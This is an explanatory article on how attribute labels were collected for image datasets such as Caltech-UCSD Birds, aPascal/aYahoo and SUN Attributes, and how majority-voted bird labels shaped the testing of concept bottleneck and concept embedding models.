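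Van Horn and colleagues estimate that workers filtering the photographs for a species also rejected, on average, 11.6% of those that did show the species, and that these tended to include the most difficult ones. The dataset may therefore contain fewer obscured or awkwardly posed birds than a birdwatcher's own photographs.

The same group made a successor, NABirds, with 48,562 photographs in 555 categories. Experts checked its species labels and gave separate categories to males, females or young birds where they look clearly different. Visipedia's *Datasets*, the makers' own list, mentions part locations for NABirds but no attributes. NABirds therefore could not simply replace Caltech-UCSD Birds in research on concept-based interpretability.

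### Photographs that are also in ImageNet

Caltech's web page for the dataset opens with a warning that some of the photographs are also in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of the test photographs. The warning also covers networks pretrained on any photographs from Flickr.

The animal dataset had a different problem, because the network had trained on other photographs of the supposedly new animals. In ordinary bird classification, the species are meant to be familiar and only the test photographs should be new. ImageNet's labels for the shared photographs may also be less specific, since it has only 59 bird categories, one of which covers all albatrosses. Even so, a network may recognise a photograph it has trained on more easily than a new one.

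Koh and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the warning applies to their bird results. Caltech doesn't say how many photographs are shared, so it is hard to tell how much they raise the scores. The shared photographs should affect comparisons between a concept bottleneck model and an ordinary classifier less than the scores themselves, because Koh and colleagues built both from the same pretrained network.

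## Labels for objects and scenes in aPascal/aYahoo and SUN Attributes

Workers also looked at the pictures to label aPascal/aYahoo and SUN Attributes, but these labels differ from the bird labels. An aPascal/aYahoo label describes one object, even if the photograph contains several. A SUN Attributes label describes a whole scene, and three workers voted on it.

### Thirty-two kinds of object

The aPascal photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2008, a standard object-recognition dataset in which each object already had a box around it. Farhadi and colleagues used all 20 of its classes: people, six animals (bird, cat, cow, dog, horse, sheep), seven vehicles (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, motorbike, train) and six household items (bottle, chair, dining table, potted plant, sofa, television or monitor).

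For aYahoo, Farhadi and colleagues searched Yahoo for pictures of 12 more classes: wolf, zebra, goat, donkey, monkey, statue of people, centaur, bag, building, jet ski, carriage and mug. These resemble the Pascal classes but combine attributes differently. For example, a centaur has a person's torso on a horse's body, and a carriage has wheels like a car but may be wooden. They released the aYahoo labels only as a test set, so that researchers could train attribute detectors on one group of classes and test them on another. Researchers still use the dataset, now also for concept bottleneck models, as in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026).

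Farhadi and colleagues wrote the list of 64 shapes, parts and materials themselves. A part counts only if it is visible, so an aeroplane whose wings are outside the picture should not have the label "has wing". Labelling by object also separates a rider's arms from the motorbike's handlebars, but not completely, because a rectangular box around a motorbike usually contains some of the rider.

The team measured how often Mechanical Turk workers and "experts" (the team themselves) agreed on the labels. Two experts agreed on 84.3% of labels, two workers on 84.1%, and an expert and a worker on 81.4%. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many attributes people ticked. Two people who each ticked 6 of the 64 attributes at random would agree on 83% of labels, but only 63% if each ticked 16. Still, the experts agreed with each other about as often as the workers did, so most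 of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguous questions rather than a lack of expertise.

A year later, the same group described the labeling work in *The Benefits and Challenges of Collecting Richer Object Annotations* (Endres, Farhadi and colleagues, 2010). They count 15,980 objects, slightly more than the 15,339 that Xian and colleagues list. They paid for 15,980 tasks at three cents each, which suggests that one worker labeled each object and that they collected repeated answers only for the subset used to measure agreement. A task took 42 seconds on average, or about two-thirds of a second per attribute. Endres and colleagues found that workers facing a long list of attributes often missed obvious ones, such as a cat being furry. They suggested showing several images and asking about a single attribute, as the SUN Attributes team later did.

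### How a wheel detector can learn metal

Farhadi and colleagues wanted their detectors to work on new classes, but correlated attributes made this difficult. A program trained to detect "has wheel" from photographs of cars, motorbikes, buses and trains may learn to detect metal instead, because nearly every wheel in them has metal around it. It will then find the wheels on other cars but miss those on a wooden carriage.

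Their remedy was to choose image features by comparing objects of the same class. The program describes each object by 9,751 numbers, which measure colours, textures, edges and small visual patterns in different areas of the box. For each class separately, it then fits a model that predicts whether an object has a wheel:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{i} \log\left(1 + e^{-t_i\, w \cdot x_i}\right) + \lambda \sum_{d} |w_d|$$

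The first sum runs over the objects of one class, such as cars. $x_i$ is the list of features for car $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 if the car has a visible wheel and −1 if it does not. The second sum penalises every non-zero weight, so most of the weights $w_d$ become zero and only a few useful features remain. The program repeats this for motorbikes, buses and trains, pools the selected features, and uses only those to train a single wheel detector on all the classes.

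A made-up example with two features shows why this helps. The training set has 100 cars, 20 with hidden wheels, and 100 sheep.

| Photographs | Number | With metallic texture | With a round shape near the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with visible wheels | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Cars with hidden wheels | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Sheep | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Across all 200 photographs, metallic texture correctly predicts whether there are wheels in 180 (90%) and round shape in 178 (89%). Among the cars alone, metallic texture is useless because every car has it, but round shape is right for 88 out of 100. Within-class selection therefore keeps round shape and drops metallic texture, so the resulting detector might find the wheel on a wooden carriage.

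In this example, metallic texture is also a perfect sign that the object is a car. Farhadi and colleagues describe the problem as a confusion between two attributes, but it also arises when a detector recognises the class instead of the attribute. A feature that only identifies cars cannot distinguish one car from another, so the same selection removes it. The 2009 work described the basic problem 11 years before Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, and researchers are still testing those models for it.

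### What within-class selection gained

The labels for wheels and metal have a correlation of 0.71 in aPascal but only 0.17 in aYahoo, so aYahoo is a good test of whether a detector has learned one in place of the other. Farhadi and colleagues trained detectors on aPascal with and without the selection step.

| Measure | All features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted wheels and predicted metal in aYahoo | 0.56 | 0.28 |
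| Objects of new classes identified from a written description | 25.2% | 32.5% |
| Reports of a missing typical attribute that were correct | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Reports of an unexpected attribute that were correct | 24.5% | 47.3% |

Selection removed much of the false correlation, although the predictions were still more correlated than the labels. It also nearly doubled the accuracy of reports such as "this motorbike has cloth", but more than half were still wrong. For instance, one detector reported a horn on a bicycle with curved handlebars.

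Farhadi and colleagues expected no benefit from feature selection when training and test photographs showed the same classes, because wheels and metal then occur together equally often in both. A wheel detector that has learned to detect metal can therefore score well on new photographs of familiar classes. They recommended tests that only a detector of the right property should pass. They tested their detectors on new classes and checked which parts of the image produced a detection. Without feature selection, the detectors tended to respond to regions showing something correlated with the attribute.

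Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014) later found much smaller gains in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, which tested within-class selection on the birds and on 25 of the aPascal/aYahoo attributes. They used average precision, which is 1 if a detector ranks every image with the attribute above every image without it. For classes absent from training, selection raised the score from 0.184 to 0.191 on the birds and left it at 0.273 on the objects. This test used fewer object attributes and a different final classifier, so it does not refute the earlier results, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the set-up.

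Jayaraman and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, give two reasons why selection can fail. A single class has few photographs, so some features will match an attribute by chance. Attributes can also be correlated within a class. For example, cars photographed from the side show both wheels and doors, so comparing cars with cars may not separate the two.

The method also needs image-level labels, so it cannot run on Animals with Attributes, which has no elephants labelled as tuskless to compare with the tusked ones.

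Jayaraman and colleagues also used image-level labels for testing. They collected photographs of familiar classes in which an attribute differs from the class's usual value, such as cats with hidden ears. Their method, which discourages using the same image features to detect unrelated attributes, raised the score on these exceptions from 0.285 to 0.332 for the objects, but lowered the score on all photographs of the familiar classes from 0.377 to 0.302. (For the birds, it raised both scores.) The researchers expected this kind of trade-off, because relying on a correlation helps when the test photographs have the same correlation. An ordinary test can therefore give a higher score to the detector that is worse at recognising the attribute itself.

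### A vocabulary from comparisons of scenes

Patterson and Hays (2012) introduced the scene dataset in *SUN Attribute Database*, and the 2014 journal paper by Patterson and colleagues explains how they made it. They got most of its vocabulary from workers.

The SUN Attributes team first asked Mechanical Turk workers to describe typical pictures from 707 scene categories. The descriptions mentioned materials, surface properties, functions (what people might do there), spatial layout and objects. The team then showed workers two groups of scenes and asked what was present in one group but not the other. With one scene in each group, workers named incidental details such as "yellow shirt". With many scenes in each, they could rarely find anything that a whole group shared. Two scenes in each group worked best, and the team ran this comparison more than 6,000 times.

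They merged near-synonyms such as "dirt" and "soil", dropped objects and aesthetic judgements, and discarded anything that came up in less than 1% of trials. They also added some spatial attributes from earlier research that the workers had not mentioned. The final list has 102 attributes: 38 materials, 36 functions, 13 surface properties and 15 spatial attributes. (The text of the journal paper has 11 surface properties and 17 spatial attributes, but the full list in its appendix has 13 and 15.)

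The labelled set has 20 photographs from each of 717 categories, for a total of 14,340. The journal paper's abstract incorrectly gives 707 categories, which is the number of typical pictures in the first step.

### Three votes on each label

In each labelling task, workers saw a grid of 48 photographs and were asked to click on those with a given attribute. About 800 workers labelled the whole dataset once. The team then chose 38 whose work they trusted, and members of this group labelled everything twice more. Hays Lab's *SUN Attribute Database* (2011), the dataset's web page, provides three workers' annotations for every photograph and attribute, about 4.4 million answers in total.

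Only 8% of the answers are positive, so a worker who never clicked on anything would be right most of the time. Patterson and colleagues therefore checked about 600 positive and 600 negative answers separately, and judged about 93% of each to be reasonable. Because most answers are negative, even this small error rate could mean many missed attributes. In every 100 answers, about 7.4 of the 8 positives would be right and about 6.4 of the 92 negatives would be wrong. If these rates hold throughout the dataset, individual workers missed nearly half of the attributes that the researchers would have marked. This fits the finding of Endres and colleagues that workers overlook attributes, even though the SUN workers considered only one attribute at a time.

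Repeated votes reduce such omissions. If each worker misses a true attribute 46% of the time and the misses are independent, all three will miss it about 10% of the time. In their experiments, Patterson and colleagues counted an attribute as present if it had two or three votes and absent if it had none. They left out images with a single vote, which tended to be borderline cases.

The average of the three votes gives a graded value of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. It can reflect how strongly a scene shows an attribute, since a few weeds between paving stones will probably get fewer votes for "vegetation" than a forest. But one careless worker can change the value just as much. If a share $p$ of people would say that a scene has the attribute, the probability of $k$ positive votes from three randomly chosen people is

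$$P(k) = \binom{3}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{3-k}$$

Suppose half of all people find a lake view soothing. The scene then has a 50% chance of counting as soothing, a 12.5% chance of counting as not soothing and a 37.5% chance of being left out. Three votes are enough to reveal many disputed labels, but estimating the share of people who find the scene soothing to within ten percentage points usually takes about a hundred votes.

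### Soothing, stressful and other hard cases

The SUN list includes "soothing", "stressful" and "scary" among its spatial attributes. Workers were told to mark a spatial attribute only if it was present. This is clear enough for "far-away horizon", but whether a scene is stressful depends on who is looking at it. In the team's analysis, "stressful" was the attribute most correlated with cockpits, which a nervous passenger might find stressful but a pilot might not.

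For an attribute like "stressful", more votes will give a better estimate of how many people find the scene stressful, but they will not converge on a correct answer, and the estimate will depend on which people the researchers ask. In SUN Attributes, two of the three votes came from the group of 38, so the majority label largely reflects the opinions of a small, carefully selected group.

The selection process could also have affected such labels. Patterson and colleagues flagged workers for review if they marked an attribute much more or less often than average. This helps find workers who click at random, but it also flags someone who finds most places stressful. The team excluded only workers whose answers were clearly wrong, which should have protected many people with unusual tastes, though it is unclear what would count as a clearly wrong answer about stress.

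The same difficulty arises when researchers test a detector. One of the team's detectors marked a crowded subway car as stressful. This counted as an error under the labels, but Patterson and colleagues thought the detector was arguably right. Accuracy on "stressful" therefore measures agreement with the voters, whereas a detector that disagrees with the labels about "snow" is usually wrong.

For functions, workers had to mark an activity if it was likely to happen in a place, even if nobody was doing it, so a photograph of an empty pool can correctly have the label "swimming". Someone who checks a detector for this label by looking for swimmers will therefore misread what the label means.

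Patterson and colleagues also argue that correlated attributes are less of a problem in their dataset than in aPascal/aYahoo, because it is larger and more varied. "Golf" usually comes with "grass", but thousands of the photographs show grass and no golf, so a golf detector cannot rely on grass alone. The argument is reasonable for that pair, but they concede that attributes such as "vegetation", "foliage" and "leaves" overlap too much. They also split the photographs at random for training and testing, which put the same categories in both sets. Their scores therefore do not measure how well the detectors would do on new kinds of scene.

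### What the extra labels make possible, and their cost

The four datasets differ in which kinds of variation their labels can record.

| Dataset | Each label describes | Answers for each label | Total values or answers | Differences within a class | Disagreement about one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes | A class | Existing ratings of the class | 4,250 | No | No |
| aPascal/aYahoo | An object | Apparently 1 | 1.0 million | Yes | Only in the agreement test |
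| Caltech-UCSD Birds | An image | 1, with a certainty score | 3.7 million | Yes, mixed with differences between workers | No |
| SUN Attributes | An image | 3 | 4.4 million | Yes | Yes |

Because each object or image has its own labels, researchers can compare cars with visible wheels to cars without them. They can also build a harder test from examples that differ from most of their class. Where a label has repeated votes, researchers can tell whether it is disputed or clear. They cannot do this with the bird labels, which have only one answer each.

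Neither dataset was very expensive to label by the standards of modern AI research. Endres and colleagues report that the aPascal/aYahoo labels cost $559.30 in total. For SUN Attributes, Patterson and colleagues paid three cents a task at first, and later five cents with a 10% bonus, so their 4.4 million answers would have cost roughly $2,700 to $5,000. This estimate excludes Amazon's fees and more than a million early answers that the team discarded. With the same number of answers, they could have labelled about 43,000 photographs once instead of 14,340 three times.

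The cost of labeling rises as datasets grow. For *COCO Attributes*, Patterson and Hays (2016) had three workers label 20,112 objects with 196 attributes each, for about $7,240. Labeling another 285,000 objects this way would have cost $102,600. They calculated that they could label most of these for $26,712 by asking about only the 20 or so attributes most likely to apply to each object, given its class and the labels it already had.

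This saves a lot of labelling work, but it makes unusual attributes easy to miss. If annotators are first asked about attributes common in dogs, they may never be asked about the one that distinguishes a particular dog. Recording such differences was one of the main reasons for labelling objects individually.

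## Majority voting and the change from image labels to species labels

Most concept bottleneck models for birds learn from labels assigned to species rather than to individual photographs. Koh and colleagues replaced the workers' answers with a single set of labels per species, because each answer came from one person who was not a bird expert. The result is a class-attribute table like the one for animals, except that its rows come from votes over photographs.

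### The procedure

The conversion has four steps:

1. For each species and each of the 312 attributes, count the photographs in which the worker marked the attribute as present.
2. If that is more than half of the species' photographs, set the species label to "present". Otherwise, set it to "absent".
3. Give this label to every photograph of the species, whatever its own worker answered.
4. Drop every attribute that is present in fewer than ten of the 200 species after the vote. This leaves 112 attributes.

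In symbols, let $c_{ia}$ be 1 if the worker marked attribute $a$ as present in photograph $i$, and 0 if not. For a species $s$ with $n_s$ photographs, the species label is

$$\bar{c}_{sa} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i \in s} c_{ia} > \frac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and attribute $a$ stays in the dataset if $\sum_s \bar{c}_{sa} \geq 10$.

The formula follows the paper's wording, but Koh and colleagues do not discuss ties or explain how "not visible" answers count. The treatment of "not visible" answers can change a species label. Suppose workers marked the legs as black in 28 of 60 crow photographs, as another colour in 4, and as not visible in the other 28. If "not visible" counts as a vote for "absent", black legs get 47% of the vote and the species is labelled as not having them. If the vote excludes those photographs, black legs get 28 of 32 votes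 (88%) and the species is labelled as having them.

The test photographs also got new labels, although the paper's wording could suggest that they kept their original ones, since it describes the shared labels as an assumption about birds "in the training data". PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, part of a software library for concept-based models, adapts the original loading program and reads the training, validation and test labels from the same processed folder.

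The published results also fit this. Koh and colleagues report about 97% concept accuracy on test photographs. A CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on species labels matched 94.6% of species labels but only 81.1% of the workers' answers, so 97% would be very hard to reach if the workers' answers were used for testing.

The processed files still contain the workers' certainty scores, but the loading program ignores them by default. Later papers, such as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), have generally used the 112 attributes unchanged.

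### What the vote does to two species

Suppose a species has 60 photographs and workers marked "black wing" as present in 33 of them (55%). Majority voting labels all 60 photographs "present", which changes 27 labels from absent to present. If workers had marked four fewer photographs, all 60 would be labeled "absent", and 29 labels would change from present to absent.

Whether the 27 flips are improvements depends on why the workers answered as they did. Perhaps 10 of them saw black wings and called them grey, 9 could not see the wings, and 8 were looking at young birds with brown wings. The vote would then correct the first 10 labels. The next 9 would become labels that are probably true of the bird but that nobody can check in the photograph. The last 8 would change from right to wrong.

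The red-winged blackbird, one of the 200 species, is a harder case because its sexes look different. Males are black with a red patch on the shoulder, while females are brown and streaked. The table below assumes that there are 40 photographs of males and 20 of females, and that every worker answered correctly.

| Attribute | Males (40) | Females (20) | Share marked present | Species label | Labels that become false |
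|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | Present | Absent | 67% | Present | 20 |
| Brown wing | Absent | Present | 33% | Absent | 20 |
| Striped breast | Absent | Present | 33% | Absent | 20 |

The image labels here had no errors, so the majority vote only adds them. All 60 false labels are on photographs of females, which are now labeled as if they showed males. Correcting a model's concept scores for a female bird to match these labels would therefore make the scores describe a male.

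Koh and colleagues call the shared labels an approximation that is "mostly true for this dataset", with exceptions caused by hidden parts and differences between sexes and ages. They do not measure how common the exceptions are.

Voting can also handle their example of red and rufous bellies poorly. If 40 of 60 workers choose "red" and 20 choose "rufous", the species is labelled red. But if 25 choose "red", 25 "rufous" and 10 "orange", no option has a majority, so the species gets no belly colour. Voting counts each option separately, so the result does not reflect that the workers agreed on a reddish belly and differed only over the word.

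### Which attributes remain

According to the list of retained attributes in PyTorch Concepts, the ten-species rule left all 28 questions about the birds with at least one option, but many with only a few. Eye colour, for example, went from 14 options to one, "black".

The workers could choose "red" or "rufous" for each of 16 parts or areas of the bird, but none of these 32 attributes remains. Dropping them removed the disagreement over red and rufous bellies from the data without resolving it. A CBM trained on the 112 attributes has no concept for the red of a male cardinal, although most people would probably mention that colour first. Nearly all the remaining colour attributes are brown, grey, yellow, black, white or buff. Green, orange and pink are gone, and blue remains only for the forehead and crown.

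The body shape "gull-like" is also missing from the 112 attributes. The dataset includes eight species of gull, but even if the vote gave that shape to all eight, it would need two more species to pass the threshold.

Koh and colleagues say only that the bird attributes they dropped were too sparse. They explain a similar filter on their X-ray data more fully, saying that rare features had too few positive examples to learn from and made the final predictions worse. The same concern is reasonable for birds, since an attribute present in three species would have only about 90 positive training photographs. However, an attribute that few species share is also especially useful for telling those species from the rest.

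### How often species labels match the workers' answers

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much the conversion changed. For each pair of a photograph and one of the 112 attributes, they checked whether the species label matches the worker's answer. They also repeated the count using only answers above a chosen level of certainty. If $K_t$ is the set of pairs with a certainty score of at least $t$, and $s(i)$ is the species in photograph $i$, then

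$$\text{Agreement}(t) = \frac{1}{|K_t|} \sum_{(i,a) \in K_t} \mathbf{1}\big[c_{ia} = \bar{c}_{s(i)a}\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they differ.

With $t = 1$, every pair counts and agreement is about 82%, so the conversion changed roughly 18% of the labels. With $t = 4$, only answers marked "definitely" count. These make up about 55% of the pairs, and agreement among them is about 84%.

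Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural and does not come mainly from unsure workers. The small rise from leaving out every guess and every part marked "not visible" supports this conclusion. But certainty scores measure only workers' own doubts, so answers marked "definitely" can still differ only in wording, as with red and rufous.

In 64–65% of the disagreements between image and species labels, the worker marked the attribute as present but the species label is "absent". Hidden parts probably don't explain most of these cases, since a worker who cannot see the legs should not mark a leg colour. More likely causes are birds that look different from most of their species and workers who chose a less popular word. A few workers did describe parts that were out of view. For example, Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of a bird's head that is labelled with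 attributes of the body and tail.

In the other 35–36%, as with the crow behind its branch, the species label is "present" and the worker's answer is "absent". Poor visibility probably explains many of these cases, since agreement is lower for attributes that are hard to see, such as those of the tail, than for overall colour and size.

### Why another count finds only 57.5%

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, report a much lower figure for what seems to be the same comparison, with only 57.5% of the workers' answers matching the species labels. They wanted to compare the quality of the original dataset's labels with that of the labels in SUB, a set of synthetic bird images.

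Their count differs in two ways. It covers the 17 attributes that appear both in SUB and among the 112. More importantly, for each attribute it includes only photographs whose species label is "present". Their figure therefore shows, for example, how often a worker marked "black wing" in photographs of species that are supposed to have black wings.

If every photograph has a vote, this figure cannot be below 50%, because a species gets the label only when more than half of its photographs have it. So 57.5% is close to the minimum, and many of these labels must have won by margins as narrow as 33 to 27. (It could be lower than 50% if the vote skipped "not visible" answers that the comparison then counted as "absent".)

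Bader and colleagues also report agreement over all photographs. It is 79.4% for the attributes shared with SUB and 82.5% for all 112 attributes, in line with the figure from Saralajew and colleagues. The overall figure is higher because most species labels are "absent", and it is easy to agree that, for example, a crow has no yellow belly.

### The score of a program that always answers "absent"

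Much of the agreement is easy to reach because most species labels are "absent". Only about 22 of the 112 labels for a typical species are "present", so a program that answered "absent" to every question without looking at the photograph would be right about the other 90, a concept accuracy of 80%. It would score 0% on the measure that gave 57.5% for the workers.

Bader and colleagues tested a model that behaves almost like this, using a separate network to predict each attribute. When they gave synthetic birds an attribute that the species normally lacks, the model detected it in 0.39% of cases and never predicted the replaced attribute. It still scored 79.4% on ordinary bird photographs, and the estimate that a fifth of the labels are "present" is based mainly on this score.

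About a fifth of the labels are "present", although Koh and colleagues give an average ratio of about 1 to 9 between present and absent labels. The two figures differ because averaging the ratios of individual attributes gives rare attributes more influence. If one attribute has a ratio of 1 to 1 and another has 1 to 17, the average is 1 to 9, even though 28% of their labels are "present". Koh and colleagues used the individual ratios as weights in training, so that missing a present attribute increased the loss more than wrongly predicting an absent one.

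The following table shows what we would expect for 1,000 typical photograph-attribute pairs, based on the estimate of a fifth and the results of Saralajew and colleagues.

| | Worker marked it present | Worker marked it absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species label is "present" | 136 | 64 | 200 |
| Species label is "absent" | 116 | 684 | 800 |
| Total | 252 | 748 | 1,000 |

The workers' answers match the species labels in 820 cases, and the program that always answers "absent" matches them in 800. Judged by overall agreement, people who looked at the photographs did hardly better than a program that did not. The difference is clear only when the two kinds of label are counted separately. The workers match 68% of the "present" labels and 86% of the "absent" ones, while the program matches 0% and 100%. (The 17 attributes in the smaller count seem to be worse than average, since the workers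 matched only 57.5% of their "present" labels.)

The vote also removes many of the positive labels in the table. Workers marked 252 attributes as present, and the species labels contradict 116 of them (46%), compared with 18% of all labels.

### Corrected errors and lost differences

Majority voting works best when an attribute is the same in every photograph of a species and workers make independent mistakes. If each worker is right 70% of the time, a majority of 60 workers is right about 99.9% of the time. Crows have black wings, for example, and voting can recover that fact cheaply and reliably from careless answers. Collecting several new answers for each of 3.7 million labels would have cost far more.

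Majority voting works less well when workers make the same mistake. If most workers label a species' buff belly as white, the vote assigns the wrong colour to every photograph of that species, including those that a more careful worker had labelled correctly.

A result from Saralajew and colleagues seems to support voting. They trained a CBM on the workers' original answers, and its predictions matched 80.0% of those answers but 84.1% of the species labels, which were not used in training. We would expect this if the workers' errors were partly random and averaged out in training. Saralajew and colleagues take this and similar results as a sign that the two sets of labels are "substantially consistent".

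The model's four-point gain is weak evidence, because a program that always answers "absent" gains about five points from the switch to species labels. In the table above, that program matches 75% of the workers' answers and 80% of the species labels. Much of the model's improvement could therefore reflect the larger share of "absent" among the species labels.

We therefore know that the vote changed about 18% of the labels, but not how many of those changes were corrections. The claim that birds of a species "mostly" share their attributes could still be right, since some of the 18% must be worker error. But the claim is about an average over species, and it can be badly wrong for species in which the sexes differ. NABirds avoids this problem where it has separate categories for males, females and young birds. To find out how good the 112 labels are, someone would have to collect second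 answers for a sample of photographs, preferably from birdwatchers, and record the sex and age of each bird.

The vote discards some information that would have been easy to keep. In the original dataset's table of percentages, an attribute marked in 33 of 60 photographs has a value of 55%, and one marked in 57 of 60 has a value of 95%. The processed label is 1 in both cases. Percentages would show which labels are doubtful, although every photograph of a species would still have the same percentages.

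Preserving the differences between photographs requires using the workers' own answers, which are noisy. Saralajew and colleagues trained models of their own design on these answers, weighting each answer by its certainty score: 1 for "definitely", 0.75 for "probably", 0.4 for "guessing" and 0.1 for "not visible". With these weights, the crow's hidden legs have little influence on what the model learns about black legs, and a female blackbird is still labelled as having brown wings. But a wrong colour still gets full weight if the worker marked it "definitely".

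## How the datasets became the standard test for concept-based methods

Researchers who later studied concept bottleneck models reused Koh and colleagues' converted bird labels and much of their experiment. Papers published as late as November 2026 use the same 112 concepts and the same split of 4,796 training, 1,198 validation and 5,794 test photographs.

### The first tests on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested whether predicting through named concepts makes a model less accurate. They compared independent, sequential and joint concept bottleneck models (CBMs) with an ordinary classifier built from the same pretrained network. The last column of the table shows results from a second test, with swapped backgrounds.

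| Model | Wrong species | Wrong concepts | Wrong species, backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary classifier | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probes) | 62.7% |

The joint CBM was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary classifier, a difference of about 140 test photographs. The other two, whose concept scores are not trained to help predict the species, were more than six points less accurate.

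An ordinary classifier does not produce concept scores, so Koh and colleagues used linear probes to obtain them. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a trained network's internal values, fitted to predict one concept. The probes were wrong 9.3% of the time, three times as often as the CBMs. Even that error rate is a modest achievement, since always answering "absent" would be wrong only about 20% of the time. On the F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "absent" answers, the probes reached 0.77 and the CBMs 0.92. Koh and colleagues concluded that developers who know which concepts matter should train with them instead of trying to find them afterwards.

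They also trained a network to predict concepts and species side by side, without a bottleneck. Its species error of 16.2% was the lowest. The concept labels therefore seem to have helped as extra training data, while the bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat. But a network without a bottleneck does not allow interventions.

The second dataset had 36,369 knee X-rays. The task was to grade arthritis using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists had graded the concepts for each image, so two knees with the same arthritis grade could have different concept labels. The best CBMs had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary model, and a sequential CBM trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the ordinary model trained on all of it. CBMs showed no such advantage on the birds, so the bottleneck's effect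 on performance depended on the dataset from the start.

To test the models on swapped backgrounds, Koh and colleagues made a variant of the bird dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own kind of background, so black-billed cuckoos, for example, always appeared on forest paths. For the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds, and the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops. The CBMs performed better than the ordinary classifier. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that several species share each concept, so the training images show each concept against several backgrounds.

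This weakens the link between concept and background but does not remove it. In training, the place still identifies the species, and the species determines all 112 labels. A detector for "black wing" could get every training label right by memorising the places where black-winged species appear. The CBMs may have relied on place to some extent, since they still misidentified about half of the test birds. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

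### Concept embedding models

A CBM can do badly when its concepts leave out something that matters for the category. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, showed that accuracy on the birds falls when a CBM trains with only a fraction of the concepts. One remedy is to add unlabelled units to the bottleneck, but the final prediction can then rely on those units, and correcting a concept has less effect. Their alternative, the concept embedding model (CEM), gives each labelled concept more room by replacing its single score with a vector. It works as follows:

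1. A network turns the image into a list of internal values.
2. For each concept $i$, two small layers turn this list into two vectors, $v_i^+$ for "present" and $v_i^-$ for "absent".
3. A scoring function, the same for all concepts, takes both vectors and gives the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present.
4. The model mixes the two vectors according to that probability:

$$v_i = v_i^- + p_i\,(v_i^+ - v_i^-)$$

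5. It joins the mixed vectors of all the concepts end to end, and a linear layer predicts the category from them.

Suppose the vectors for "black legs" in the crow photograph are (0.9, 0.2) for present and (−0.3, 0.5) for absent, and the predicted probability of "present" is 0.4. The model passes on the weighted average, (0.18, 0.38). If a user corrects the probability to 1, it passes on (0.9, 0.2) instead. To make the model respond well to such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replace randomly chosen probabilities with the true labels during training.

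A concept embedding model (CEM) computes both of a concept's vectors from the image. If two photographs both get the top score for black wings, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) passes the same number to its final layer for both, while a CEM may pass a different vector for each. With the usual 16 numbers per concept, a CEM's final layer receives 1,792 numbers for 112 concepts, compared with 112 for a CBM.

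On the standard bird test, a CEM's extra capacity makes little difference. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared a CEM with a "hard" CBM, which passes on only 0 or 1 for each concept. They tested both models on the full bird and animal labels and on versions with most of the concepts removed.

| Task accuracy | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
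|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |

With all the concepts available, the two models score within a point of each other. The CEM does better only when concepts are missing, which is the situation it was designed for, and the researchers had to remove concepts from the standard datasets to create that situation.

### Bird photographs without the bird labels

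Other researchers kept the photographs and species names but looked for concepts elsewhere. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) introduced a way to turn an already trained classifier into a CBM. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes it, one version starts with some example images that have a concept and some that lack it. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the network's average internal values for the two groups, the concept's direction is

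$$d = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert}$$

An image scores highly for the concept if the model's internal values for that image lie far along this direction. A new final layer then learns to predict the category from the scores. Another version also gives that layer the original internal values, which preserves accuracy, but the concepts are then no longer a true bottleneck.

The example images can come from a different dataset, so the photographs in the main task need no concept labels. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a separate dataset for every task except bird classification, where the concepts are learned from the bird dataset itself. For skin lesions, the concepts come from a separate dermatology collection, and as few as eight concepts are enough to match the original classifier.

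Later versions replace example images with written phrases. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images, makes this possible by measuring how well a phrase fits an image. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), for instance, takes some of its phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts about what things have and what they are made of.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) used a language model to write its list of concepts. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) and Park's *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) both describe the method. The developer asks GPT-3 to list features of each category and filters the answers. CLIP then scores each remaining phrase against every training image. A new layer on top of a frozen classifier learns to reproduce these scores, with one unit per phrase, and a final layer predicts the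 category from a few of these units.

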